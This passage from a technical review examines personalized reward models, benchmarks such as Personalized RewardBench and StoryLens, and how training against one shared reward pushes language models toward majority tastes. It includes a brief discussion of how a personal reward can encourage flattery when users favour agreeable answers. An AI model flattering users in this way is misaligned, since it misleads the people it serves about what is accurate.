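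The same team found a bug that had inflated LoRe's published results. The released code stored each preferred answer as plain text and each rejected one as a Python list, so brackets and quotation marks identified the rejected answer. A model could choose correctly about 98% of the time by using the punctuation. After the fix, accuracy fell to about 59%, no better than the reward model that LoRe started from. According to Eldagla and colleagues, the LoRe researchers indicated in private correspondence that the bug had affected their figures.

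### A user with no history

A reward model learns user vectors only for people whose choices are in its training data. For anyone else, the developer must estimate a vector, and for someone who has made no choices, the sensible default is the shared weights. In Eldagla and colleagues' test, the shared weights worked as well for new users as for those in the training data.

Once a new user has made some choices, the methods differ in how they use them.

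| Method | Choices per new user in the tests | How it fits the new user |
|---|---|---|
| VPL | 2 to 8 | One pass through the encoder |
| VRF | 1 to 9 | One pass through the encoder |
| PAL and LoRe | 1 to 9 | A short optimization for each user |
| Shared weights plus deviation | 5 to 50 | A short optimization for each user |

Lee and colleagues found that VRF's estimate takes about 0.6 milliseconds per user, while the methods that need an optimization take 83 to 114 milliseconds. These times exclude the language model's processing of the choices. At these rates, a million users would take about ten minutes with VRF and 23 to 32 hours with the other methods.

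Adapting a reward model to a new user from a few choices can make it less accurate than a shared model. On the simulated users, PReF was right on 94.4% of pairs for users in the training data but only 81.1% for new users who had supplied nine choices. The shared model scored 90.5% on the same new users. Eldagla and colleagues found that adapting to five choices lowered accuracy by 1.2 points compared with using the shared weights, and that more choices only brought it level with them. VRF largely avoided the drop for new users on PRISM, scoring 61.6% for them and 62.1% for familiar users.

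The number of choices a method needs to learn a reader's taste depends on how much each choice reveals. Suppose half of readers are horror fans and half are comedy fans, and each picks their favorite genre 80% of the time. One choice between a horror story and a comedy identifies the reader's type with 80% accuracy, three choices with 90% and five with 94%. Predictions of the next choice would then be right 68%, 74% and 77% of the time. A consensus judge would be right 50% of the time, and the maximum possible is 80%. But if only one pair in ten compares horror with comedy, getting five useful choices takes about fifty choices in total. A reader whose tastes vary along eight independent dimensions would need even more.

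A short written summary of a user's preferences can replace the vector. In *POPI* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025), one language model writes this summary from whatever is known about the user, such as a persona or past choices. Training rewards summaries that help a second model tell the user's preferred answers from the rejected ones. Unlike a vector, a summary works with any language model, including commercial ones.

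### Personalized RewardBench

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can tell which answer suits a particular person. It has 2,830 questions about arts, lifestyle and society, each from a different user. The questions come from LaMP-QA, which also contains users' earlier posts and a rubric for each question, listing about five points that a good answer for that person should cover.

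Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to every question, one that followed the rubric and one that deliberately avoided it. The first counts as the user's preferred answer. Five annotators then rated the answers from 1 to 5. For following the rubric, the preferred answers averaged about 4.9 and the others about 1.5.

Gemini 3 Flash had the best score, 75.94% on the lifestyle questions. It scored 72.4% on arts and 75.5% on society. The models saw the question and the two answers but nothing about the user, so the 75.94% is how often a consensus judge can guess which answer follows a personal rubric. When the researchers supplied the rubric, accuracy rose to between 97.8% and 99.1%.

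Ma and colleagues explain the above-chance scores by an overlap between personal rubrics and general good sense. In one example, the rubric called for advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would expect a good answer to include. Two other clues may have helped:

- **Quality.** The paper says that the answers in a pair differ only in how well they suit the user, but annotators rated the rejected ones about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on factuality, relevance and helpfulness.
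- **Style.** A simple classifier that saw only the frequencies of words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61% to 65% of the time. Rewording all the answers barely changed the reward models' accuracy, though, so they probably relied mostly on content.

Giving the models the user's earlier posts made most of them less accurate. When a separate model first predicted the rubric from those posts, accuracy recovered and was often higher than without the posts. The benchmark has only one question per user, so it can't test how well methods such as VRF learn from several choices by the same person, which is what they do best.

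### A rubric is not a choice

None of the 2,830 users compared the two answers. The benchmark assumes they would prefer the answer that follows the rubric, which is reasonable for a practical question. But a reader might ask for a story with a twist ending and then prefer one without a twist because its characters are better.

Real choices also involve trade-offs. In Personalized RewardBench, one answer covers the listed points and the other avoids them, so choosing between them doesn't require weighing one point against another. A rubric that listed both suspense and humor wouldn't predict Ana's choice or Ben's unless it also included how much they value each quality.

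The near-perfect score with the rubric is another sign of the difference. People contradict their own earlier choices too often for any predictor to get close to 99% on their preferences, but rubric labels have almost none of that inconsistency.

### Does a better score lead to better answers?

Ma and colleagues also tested whether reward models that do well on the benchmark lead to better answers in two uses. In best-of-N selection, a small language model writes 16 answers and the reward model picks one. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the language model learns from the reward model's scores. An AI judge then graded the answers using the user's rubric.

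The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the answers was 0.26 for best-of-N and 0.37 for PPO. It was lower, between 0.03 and 0.14, for two personalized test sets that Ryan and colleagues had built from real choices. However, the comparison covers only six reward models, and with so few, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The researchers point out that each model's accuracy rests on about a thousand pairs, but that doesn't make up for the small number of models.

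Benchmark accuracy was only loosely linked to performance in use. InternLM2 1.8B had the lowest accuracy, averaging about 54%, but it came second of the six models in both uses. The PPO results were also erratic, and two of the six trained models ended up worse than the model before PPO. This may be because the researchers removed the penalty that keeps a trained model close to its starting point.

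The correlation is also partly built in, because the AI judge grades answers against the same rubrics that define the benchmark's preferred answers. The correlation shows that a reward model can help a language model follow rubrics, but not that users would like the resulting answers.

### Rewriting stories for a reader

In *StoryLens*, Cui, Mei and colleagues (2026) trained a personalized reward model on fiction and used it to rewrite novels. A pilot study with ten participants suggested that readers want more than a change of style. Average satisfaction with passages from eight books was 3.43 for the originals, 3.51 for rewrites in a preferred style and 4.27 for rewrites that also added detail consistent with the rest of the plot.

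The researchers collected Goodreads reviews by 780 people. Gemini 3.1 Pro summarized each person's reviews as a profile of their tastes in plot, characters, language, worldview and theme, and the researchers generated more profiles from these. For each chapter of 163 novels, Gemini wrote five versions for five different profiles. A model then ranked the versions by how well they fit each profile, and the researchers turned the rankings into pairs.

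The reward model takes a profile and a rewritten chapter and gives a score. It was trained with the Bradley-Terry loss and picked the higher-ranked version in 86% of pairs. The researchers then trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to write versions that score highly, with a penalty for versions much longer or shorter than the original.

One profile describes a reader interested in trade and wealth. In the version of *Robinson Crusoe* written for this reader, the shipwreck becomes a "repository of capital", and Crusoe values the carpenter's tools as a "means of production". The rewrite fits the profile closely, but a person who reviews novels about merchants might find it absurd.

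The 780 reviewers never saw the rewrites, so the reward model learned an AI system's predictions of what such readers would like. Ten annotators checked a sample of the rankings and agreed with 81%, but they were judging whether a version suited someone else's profile. The reward model is therefore closer to a persona-prompted judge than to a model of individual readers' choices.

The main evidence that training worked is also circular. The trained writing model beat its earlier version in 80% of comparisons, but the reward model used to train it judged those comparisons. Its score on a separate automatic measure of how well a text suits a reader rose only from 7.59 to 7.78.

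### The case for replacing shared rewards

Gârbacea's central argument in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) is that training on averaged preferences serves an "average user" who may not exist. The mismatch grows with the number of qualities on which people differ. If 60% of readers are in the majority on each of three unrelated qualities, only 22% are in the majority on all three.

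Gârbacea also cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. She uses it only as motivation, because the theorem concerns rankings while reward models learn numerical scores. The narrower conclusion is that every way of averaging involves choosing whose preferences count.

The essay's most ambitious claim is that personalization is a Pareto improvement, a change that helps some people and harms nobody. This would be true if personalized models were never less accurate than shared ones, but the results for PReF's new users and for users with five choices show that they can be less accurate. Gârbacea also cites gains of 15% to 30% on the LaMP benchmark, but LaMP tests tasks such as writing to match a particular user, which is different from predicting which of two texts the user will prefer.

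### Data, privacy, flattery and noise

**Data.** One objection is that nobody can collect enough choices from each person. Gârbacea replies that adapters (small add-on modules for each user), well-chosen questions and learning from a few examples keep the cost manageable. At Lambert's price of a dollar or more per judgment, nine choices from each of a million users would cost at least $9 million, though users might provide them for free while using a product. A harder problem is that hundreds of choices per person brought no gain on Community Alignment.

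**Privacy.** A model of someone's preferences can reveal more than they intended. Gârbacea notes that a system can infer political views, health conditions or sexual orientation from apparently harmless style preferences. Her remedies include collecting less data, letting users inspect and delete what a system has learned, and using federated learning and differential privacy. Federated learning trains a model without gathering everyone's data in one place, and differential privacy adds random noise so that the result reveals little about any one person. Differential privacy suits the shared part of a reward model better than the personal part, which is meant to capture what is distinctive about one person. Personal weights would need other protection, such as staying on the user's own device.

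A user can read and correct a written summary of their preferences, like POPI's, but not a list of 64 numbers.

A personal reward can encourage flattery, because if a user tends to choose answers that agree with them, the reward will favor agreement. Gârbacea discusses the wider risks of filter bubbles, manipulation and locking people into their current values. She proposes "bounded personalization", in which a system may adapt tone, length, format and level of detail, while accuracy and safety stay the same for everyone. She gives the same answer to critics who worry that nobody could audit a system that behaves differently for each user.

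For fiction, it is easy to decide what to adapt to the reader, because nearly everything that could be adapted is a matter of taste. For advice, developers would have to know what each learned dimension rewards, which is hard to tell from the models. Eldagla and colleagues show that the individual dimensions in their method have no fixed meaning, since many different sets of dimensions give identical predictions. Lee and colleagues had Claude label VRF's bases, and one label was "Empathetic & Principled", which could cover both a warm tone and a habit of agreeing with the user.

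People contradict themselves, so a personal model may learn noise. Gârbacea replies that some preferences, such as communication style, are fairly stable, and that unstable ones call for better models rather than none. VRF's distributions and the penalties on personal deviations are attempts to build such models. A model that isn't constrained enough can overfit. On Community Alignment, for example, LoRe matched 99.5% of the choices it had trained on but only 61% of new ones.

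A developer could keep personal weights only for users whose new choices are predicted better by those weights than by the shared ones. This comparison works across a whole population but is too noisy for one person. With 15 test choices per user, about the median in Eldagla and colleagues' PRISM data, the standard error of one user's accuracy is about 13 percentage points. Detecting a two-point improvement for Ana alone would take thousands of her choices.

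## How training against one reward shifts a model toward the majority

A shared reward model mispredicts what readers prefer when their tastes differ from the majority's. If a developer trains a language model against its scores, that model may almost stop writing what those readers like. This can happen even when the reward model has learned exactly how many people prefer each answer.

### Two stories and one score

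Suppose many people ask a model for a short story, and it can answer with either a ghost story or a comic one. Of these readers, 70% prefer the ghost story and 30% prefer the comic one. A reward model that learns from all their choices with the Bradley-Terry formula scores the ghost story higher by

$$g = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

The policy, which is the model in training, starts out writing the comic story with probability $q_0$ and ends up writing it with probability $q$. If the comic story scores 0 and the ghost story scores $g$, training looks for the $q$ that maximizes

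$$(1-q)\,g - \beta\left[q\ln\frac{q}{q_0} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-q_0}\right]$$

The first term is the average score. The bracket is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 if the policy hasn't changed and grows as it moves away from the starting model. The regularization strength β determines how much that movement costs. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{1-q}{q} = \frac{1-q_0}{q_0}\; e^{g/\beta}$$

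Training therefore multiplies the starting odds of the ghost story by $e^{g/\beta}$. This is the two-answer case of the general rule that the trained policy is proportional to the starting policy times exp(score/β). Here $e^g$ is 7/3, so the multiplier is $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$.

| β | Multiplier | Comic stories, from a 50/50 start | Comic stories, from a 90/10 start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3 | 30% | 4.5% |
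| 0.5 | 5.4 | 16% | 2.0% |
| 0.1 | about 4,800 | 0.02% | 0.002% |

(The 90/10 start favors the ghost story.)

In this table, the policy reproduces the readers' split only when β is 1 and the policy starts evenly split between the answers. In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the trained policy almost never produces the answer a minority prefers.

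Comparing the reward with the penalty helps explain the numbers for β = 0.1. From an even start, writing only ghost stories raises the average score by 0.42. The KL divergence of that change is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the penalty is 0.69 at β = 1 but only 0.07 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the gain is six times the penalty.

Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) report in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* that developers typically use a weak penalty, with β between 0.01 and 0.1. They calculate that when preferences split 80/20 and β = 0.1, the minority's answer appears 0.0001% of the time. However, the effect of β depends on the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. A developer who shrinks the scores before training can therefore use a smaller β without sharpening the policy further.

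Without a KL penalty, even a 51/49 split in taste makes every answer follow the majority. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) describes this outcome, in which the ideal policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. A KL penalty prevents this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the starting model can produce every answer, the penalty keeps every answer's probability above zero, and concludes that the policy cannot collapse. But a probability of 0.02% is also above zero, and at that rate a fan of comic stories would need about 4,800 requests, on average, to get one.

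### How uneven the start is

Xiao and colleagues found that real starting models can be far more lopsided than 90/10. They sampled two answers to each prompt from a starting model and compared how likely the model was to produce each. One answer often had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. The researchers suspect that length is the cause, because a text's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words or word fragments and so shrinks quickly as the text gets longer.

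This evidence probably overstates the problem for readers. Someone who wants a comic story would be happy with any of thousands of them, so the relevant starting point is the combined probability of all comic stories. That can be close to 50% even if individual stories have very different probabilities. If scores don't vary among comic stories or among ghost stories, the formula above applies directly to the two groups' combined probabilities.

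### When the judge always picks the majority's favorite

So far, the reward has contained an accurate record of the 30%, but a consensus judge removes it. If an AI judge picks the ghost story every time it compares the two stories, the reward model is trained on a 100/0 split and, as with a majority-vote label, a larger score gap always fits the data better.

Slocum and colleagues write the trained policy in a form that makes the consequence plain. Each answer's probability is proportional to

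$$\text{starting probability} \times p^{1/\beta}$$

where $p$ is the share of judgments in its favor. For the comic story, $p$ is now 0, so the ideal policy never writes it, whatever the value of β.

In practice, the score gap stays finite. From an even start with β = 1, the model writes the comic story 12% of the time at a gap of 2, 1.8% at a gap of 4, and 0.03% at a gap of 8. These figures don't depend on how many readers like comic stories, because the judge's labels would be the same whether readers split 51/49 or 99/1.

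Some developers skip the reward model and use a judge's yes-or-no verdict as the reward, 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. If the two answers start out equally likely, the ideal policy gives the rejected one 27% of the time at β = 1 and 0.005% at β = 0.1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image generators on such verdicts with β set to 0.01 or 0.02, and credits the KL penalty with reducing mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few kinds of output. By the formula, a reward gap of 1 at β = 0.01 would multiply the odds in favor of the accepted answer by $e^{100}$, so any remaining variety must come from training that stops well short of the ideal policy or from a judge that accepts many different images.

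Training can reduce variety even when the judge accepts both stories. In theory, two accepted answers keep their starting proportions, but a real network can't represent every distribution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that when the network can't represent the ideal distribution, any policy with a slightly larger share of accepted answers eventually beats one that stays closer to the starting model as β shrinks. Training therefore tends to move toward a narrow set of safe answers.

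### When the derivation doesn't apply

The derivation assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Real training usually stops before that point, so the shift is smaller than the table shows. Xiao and colleagues point out that stopping early reduces the bias but can't remove it, because the target is biased.

The derivation also assumes that the 30% reflects taste. Suppose instead that every reader prefers the ghost story but picks the other one 30% of the time through haste or indifference. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.85, but now a policy that writes only ghost stories serves everyone. Slocum and colleagues note that annotators disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that researchers attribute much of this to random noise. When disagreement is noise, a small β works like a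 majority vote that cancels errors. Distinguishing the two cases would require having the same people repeat their judgments.

Another assumption is that the prompt does not reveal the reader's taste. The formula applies to each prompt separately, so if a reader asks for something funny, the comic story wins the comparison for that prompt. The collapse then affects only what the model writes when readers don't say what they like.

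### Whether asking still works

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found that training can remove this escape. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. For each of six pairs of values, they trained one copy of a model toward each side. Every training example favored that side, as it would with a consensus judge.

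They then tested the models on new questions. Some questions were neutral, with no hint of which view the user wanted, and others told the model to answer from one side. GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 soon chose the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions. With more training, they became worse at giving the other side's answer on request. Some versions that no longer picked the other side's answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, but that ability later declined too.

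The same thing happened when the researchers used reinforcement learning on Llama, and when they trained GPT-4.1 mini with direct preference optimization (DPO), which updates the policy from preference pairs without a separate reward model. In both cases, a weaker penalty made the loss worse.

The models seemed to fail mostly because they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view. Outright refusal to give that answer explained only a small share of the failures. When Dierking and colleagues briefly trained the damaged Llama models to identify the matching answer, their ability to follow either side rose from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept their default lean. Part of that recovery may be due to the similar wording of the two tasks.

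The study covers values rather than stories, and ordinary training data mix many kinds of preference, so the loss may be smaller in practice. The repair also suggests that developers could include prompts in the training data that state a taste, with answers that fit it, so the model keeps training on the minority's style even if its default narrows.

### What it costs to serve the minority

Suppose a model can't tell who is asking, writes one story per request, and pleases a reader only with the reader's favorite kind. If most readers prefer another kind, a developer who wants the model to keep writing comic stories has to accept that it will please fewer readers on average.

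| Policy | Ghost fans pleased | Comic fans pleased | All readers pleased | Pleased by at least one of three stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only ghost stories | 100% | 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 70% ghost, 30% comic | 70% | 30% | 58% | 88% |
| Half and half | 50% | 50% | 50% | 88% |

The collapsed policy pleases the most readers on the first story. Matching the readers' split lowers the share who are pleased from 70% to 58%, because many ghost fans now get comic stories and most comic fans still get ghost stories. Matching can please more readers only if they can ask again or choose from several drafts. Whether a fairer split justifies pleasing fewer readers on the first try is a value judgment.

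The three papers below propose different remedies. The first aims for the middle row of the table, the second aims for something like the bottom row, and the third lets the developer choose a point between collapse and matching.

### Matching the split

Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give each answer the probability that its score implies, so that a 70/30 reward produces 70/30 answers from any starting point. They looked for a bonus $R(\pi)$, depending on an answer's own probability $\pi$, that would guarantee this. The requirement leads to a differential equation:

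$$\pi R''(\pi) + 2R'(\pi) + \frac{1}{\pi} = 0$$

Its solution is $R(\pi) = -\ln \pi$, plus terms that don't affect training. Averaged over all answers, this bonus is the entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. Training then maximizes the average score plus the entropy, with no reference to the starting model. In the two-story example, the odds of a ghost story are exactly $e^g$, or 7 to 3. Xiao and colleagues also prove that the standard KL penalty lacks this property in general, and that using other common measures of distance from the starting model doesn't fix the problem.

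On its own, the method produced bad text. Nearly all possible texts are gibberish, which the reward model has never learned to score, so a bonus for spreading out rewards the policy for writing some of it. One sample answer repeats "thank" hundreds of times. Perplexity is usually lower for more fluent text, and with OPT-1.3B, a small model, it rose from about 7 to 2,344.

Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy bonus only to answers that are reasonably probable under the starting model, and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. They tested this conditional version on OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B, using a public preference dataset with 112,000 training examples. For each test prompt, they sampled two answers and measured the gap between the policy's relative preference and the reward model's, where zero is a perfect match.

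| Model and training | Mismatch | Perplexity | Average length | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, standard | 2.23 | 4.82 | 108 | 1.05 |
| Llama-2-7B, conditional matching | 1.57 | 5.64 | 254 | 0.79 |
| OPT-1.3B, standard | 1.16 | 6.81 | 110 | 1.85 |
| OPT-1.3B, conditional matching | 0.68 | 7.08 | 229 | 1.71 |

The mismatch fell by 29% for Llama and 41% for OPT. The OPT figure comes from runs with β = 0.1, although the theory calls for β = 1. With β = 1, the best reduction for OPT was 24%.

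The answers became more than twice as long and somewhat less fluent, and their entropy fell, which is odd for a method built on an entropy bonus. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the conditional version concentrates on the answers above its probability threshold. They did not measure whether people liked the new answers more or less, so perplexity is the only measure of any loss in average quality. Both models are also far behind current ones.

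Matching can restore a split in readers' preferences only if the scores reflect it. If a reward model has learned from a consensus judge's verdicts to score comic stories 4 points below the alternative, comic stories would make up 1.8% of the answers under perfect matching, no matter how many readers wanted them.

### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) analyzes groups of readers instead of individual answers. Its "impossibility result" sets a lower limit on how much worse a policy trained on one shared reward must be for a group than a policy trained for that group alone. The limit rises as the group gets smaller, as its preferences become more distinct and as β shrinks.

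The theorem shows that one reward can't serve every group as well as its own reward would. Learning a separate reward for each group doesn't remove the conflict, as Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge, because a single policy still has to answer everyone. They therefore need a rule for compromise, and they borrow one from egalitarian ethics: make the worst-off group as well off as possible. The method has two stages:

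1. **Find the groups.** The researchers start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that best predicts that person's choices. They retrain each reward model on the people assigned to it, then repeat both steps until the groups settle.
2. **Train the policy.** At every step, they find the group that the current policy serves worst and adjust the policy to raise that group's score.

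A small experiment used GPT-2 to write movie reviews. In the preference data, 80% of the simulated people wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A policy trained on a single reward wrote positive but long reviews, while the max-min policy wrote reviews that were both positive and short.

The larger experiment used Tulu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. When the two groups were the same size, a single reward model correctly predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When the first group was ten times larger, accuracy rose to 71.6% for that group and fell to 42% for the smaller one, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

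The researchers then trained policies and had GPT-4 judge the policies' answers against the original model's on 50 prompts, using each group's preferences. The table averages the results over three pairs of groups.

| Training | Win rate, group A | Win rate, group B |
|---|---|---|
| Max-min | 56.6% | 57.2% |
| Single reward, equal groups | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Single reward, group A ten times larger | 55.0% | 45.4% |

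Max-min training helped group B with no visible loss for group A, but the gain is less certain than it looks in the last row. The researchers describe training the max-min reward models on equal groups, so the fair comparison is with the middle row, which puts group B's gain at about four points. That is smaller than the standard error of a single win rate, which is about seven points with 50 prompts.

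Whether helping one group hurts another also depends on what the groups want. A review can be both positive and short, so one answer can satisfy both groups. It is harder to write one story that is all ghosts for Ana and all comedy for Ben. When the tastes are opposed and equally strong, the max-min rule leads to the half-and-half row in the table of policies, even if comedy fans are only 1% of readers. The other 99% then get their favorite only half the time.

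The method sorted all the simulated annotators into the correct groups after four rounds, but this was easy because they followed explicit instructions. Eldagla and colleagues' results on real users suggest that real people may not form such clear groups.

Max-min training also keeps the penalty that ties the policy to a starting model, which may itself favor the majority. *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses this by building separate starting models for the majority and the minority to use in the penalty.

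### Separating diversity from closeness

Slocum and colleagues observe that the KL penalty both keeps the policy's answers probable under the starting model and rewards variety. The divergence is a cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the policy's answers are under the starting model, minus the policy's own entropy. A single coefficient, β, scales both terms, so a developer who lowers it to weaken the tie to the starting model also weakens the reward for variety.

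Their method, Soft Preference Learning, gives variety a weight of its own, called α. The trained policy is then proportional to

$$(\text{starting probability})^{\beta/\alpha} \times p^{1/\alpha}$$

Standard training is the special case in which α equals β. With α = 1, the model reproduces the readers' split, apart from the starting model's influence. In the 70/30 example with β = 0.1, setting α = 1 gives the comic story 30% from an even start and about 26% from the 90/10 start. Standard training gives it 0.02% and 0.002%, respectively.

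The ratio α/β works like a sampling temperature. The usual temperature applies to each word separately, so a few unlikely words can ruin a whole text. Soft Preference Learning instead evens out the probabilities of complete answers without changing their ranking, so the majority's favorite stays the most likely.

In one test, models wrote two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. A model trained with standard DPO wrote repeatedly about a Dr. Amelia and her ailing father. Raising its sampling temperature to 1.4 produced new characters, but also non-words and scraps of computer code. A model trained with Soft Preference Learning at a ratio of 2 varied the names and relatives, and its stories stayed mostly readable.

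In a broader test, the researchers trained Mistral 7B on HH-RLHF and sampled 16 answers to each of 500 prompts. They plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality, including win rates against GPT-4 and average reward. The method gave a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature on all nine plots, and also beat DPO with more careful rules for sampling words on six of them. Quality still fell as diversity increased.

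Their math experiments measure that fall most clearly, because each answer is right or wrong. They trained a Mistral 7B model on another preference dataset and gave it school math problems at three difficulty levels. The table shows how often it solved a problem in one try and how often at least one of 128 tries was correct.

| Problems and tries | Standard (ratio 1) | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
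| Easy, one try | 34.2% | 24.3% | 21.9% |
| Medium, one try | 9.0% | 5.8% | 5.2% |
| Hard, one try | 1.4% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Hard, 128 tries | 48.8% | 58.3% | 43.1% |

One-try accuracy on easy problems fell by more than a quarter at a ratio of only 1.1. The model did better on hard problems when it could try many times, but this benefit disappeared at 1.2. The table of policies shows the same pattern, with variety lowering the odds of success on the first attempt and raising them over several. But on two multiple-choice tests, models with ratios slightly above 1 were a little more accurate than the standard one, and their stated probabilities matched their accuracy better.

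These ratios are far too small to give the minority a proportional share. With β = 0.1 and an even start, a ratio of 1.2 gives the comic story 0.09% of the answers, and a ratio of 2 gives it 1.4%. Reaching 30% takes a ratio of 10. The researchers trained models with ratios as high as 11, and the models rarely wrote nonsense, but the researchers recommend a middle setting because quality declines. A developer using that setting would get more varied wording and plots, but the minority's taste would still be badly underrepresented. The method also can't recover a taste missing from the training judgments. If a consensus judge never picks the comic story, $p$ is 0 and the story's ideal share is 0 for any α.

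### Setting the mix directly

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that a policy can narrow even when training works perfectly, because the target is already narrow. They show that with a weak penalty, the target still tends to concentrate probability if the KL divergence is reversed, swapping the roles of the trained policy and the starting model. This reversal is commonly suggested because it has a reputation for covering many kinds of answer. The paper's method, MARA, trains toward a target that spreads probability over several good answers.

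*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* attributes mode collapse to maximizing the average reward, regardless of the penalty. It proposes a correction called inverse probability scaling.

In Dierking and colleagues' method, the developer specifies a reward and how often each perspective should appear, say 70% ghost stories and 30% comic ones. Training penalizes the policy for departing from those shares. They prove that the ideal policy changes only how often each perspective appears, so among comic stories, the best-scoring ones stay just as favored as before.

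The strength of the new penalty determines how closely the policy follows the target. The odds of a ghost story over a comic one are a weighted geometric average of the odds under ordinary training and the target odds. In the example with β = 0.1, the odds are about 4,800 to 1 under ordinary training and 7 to 3 in the target. The comic story gets only 0.9% of the answers with equal weights, and 17% with a 90% weight on the target.

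Because the target is separate from the reward, this approach can preserve a minority taste that a consensus judge missed, if the developer knows from another source how common that taste is. One AI judge decides which prompts call for a mix, and another places each sampled answer on a scale between two opposing positions. The researchers pool these ratings over many prompts, so the model doesn't have to vary its answers to any single one. In two preliminary tests with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, training raised the reward on one pair of values and brought the mix on another pair closer to its target.

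## What trained models show about lost minority tastes

In theory, training against a single score makes a model write less of what a minority of readers likes. Most of the evidence from real models is about whether training makes answers less varied, which is a separate question from whether it makes readers with minority tastes less satisfied.

A model can lose variety without losing minority tastes, and the reverse is also possible. A model that writes a thousand very different ghost stories but no comic ones could score well on variety and still disappoint readers who like comedy. A model that stops writing incoherent stories but keeps writing good ghost and comic stories becomes less varied without depriving readers of anything they like.

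### How alike the answers are

Jiang and colleagues collected Infinity-Chat partly to measure how similar AI answers to open-ended requests are. Each model answered every request 50 times. Software turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cosine similarity compares two embeddings and is 1 when they point in the same direction. For 79% of the pairings of a model with a request, the average similarity among the answers was above 0.8.

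Different models also gave similar answers. The researchers pooled 1,250 answers to each request, 50 from each of 25 models, and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas they would all have come from one if every model had a distinct style.

The researchers then tried min-p sampling, a way of choosing words designed to increase variety, but 61% of pairs of answers had a similarity above 0.8. They concluded that fixing the lack of variety would require changes in training.

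Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these results don't establish convergence. Their main objection is that Jiang and colleagues used answers to unrelated requests as the baseline, which have a median similarity of about 0.11. But two answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, whatever ideas they express. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of those pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8.

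The original pairs exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the stricter comparison doesn't explain everything. Nobody knows how much of the remainder is unusual, because there are no matching human answers to compare with. Schaeffer and colleagues collected some human answers online for three requests but suspected that AI had written most of them.

The figure of eight models has a similar problem. If the answers showed no sign of which model wrote them, the 50 most similar would come from about 22 models. Eight is closer to what distinct styles would produce, but nobody has worked out what number to expect from 25 writers who each vary in their own way.

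### One metaphor

The best-known example in the original paper is that the metaphors for time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Schaeffer and colleagues had an AI model label what time was compared to in 2,150 of the original answers and in 750 new ones from 15 recent models. The river appeared in 90% of the original answers and 81% of the new ones, while weaving appeared in only 3% of the original answers and 14% of the new ones.

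The correction makes the answers look more concentrated, because there is one dominant idea, not the two the paper described. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated but emphasize the many rare metaphors that appear alongside the river. Most of those come from five models that tend to reply with a list of options. Among answers that gave only one metaphor, 85% compared time to a river. But time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics Schaeffer's team tried, so the example is a poor guide to other requests.

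The evidence also doesn't show that only training can help. Min-p has no demonstrated effect on variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods that leave the model unchanged. Rewording the request did increase variety as measured by embeddings. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés nearly tripled one measure of how many directions the answers spread in. Among the answers the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%. However, the share of answers it couldn't classify roughly doubled, the number of distinct ideas did not reliably rise, and nobody checked whether the metaphors were still good.

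Raising the sampling temperature seems less promising. *Test-Time Scaling for Open-Ended Reasoning at Small Model Scale* (Ahmed and Elafifi, 2026) found that a higher temperature lowered the quality of a small model's answers by a net 0.64 points on a ten-point scale, as scored by an AI judge. A reader with a minority taste also doesn't need general variety, since a wider range of ghost stories doesn't help a comedy fan.

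### Counting words instead

In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) avoids the dispute over embeddings by asking for single words and counting exact matches. The study sent 96 requests, such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only.", to each of 105 models eight times, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. In 28 categories, one word made up at least 80% of all answers.

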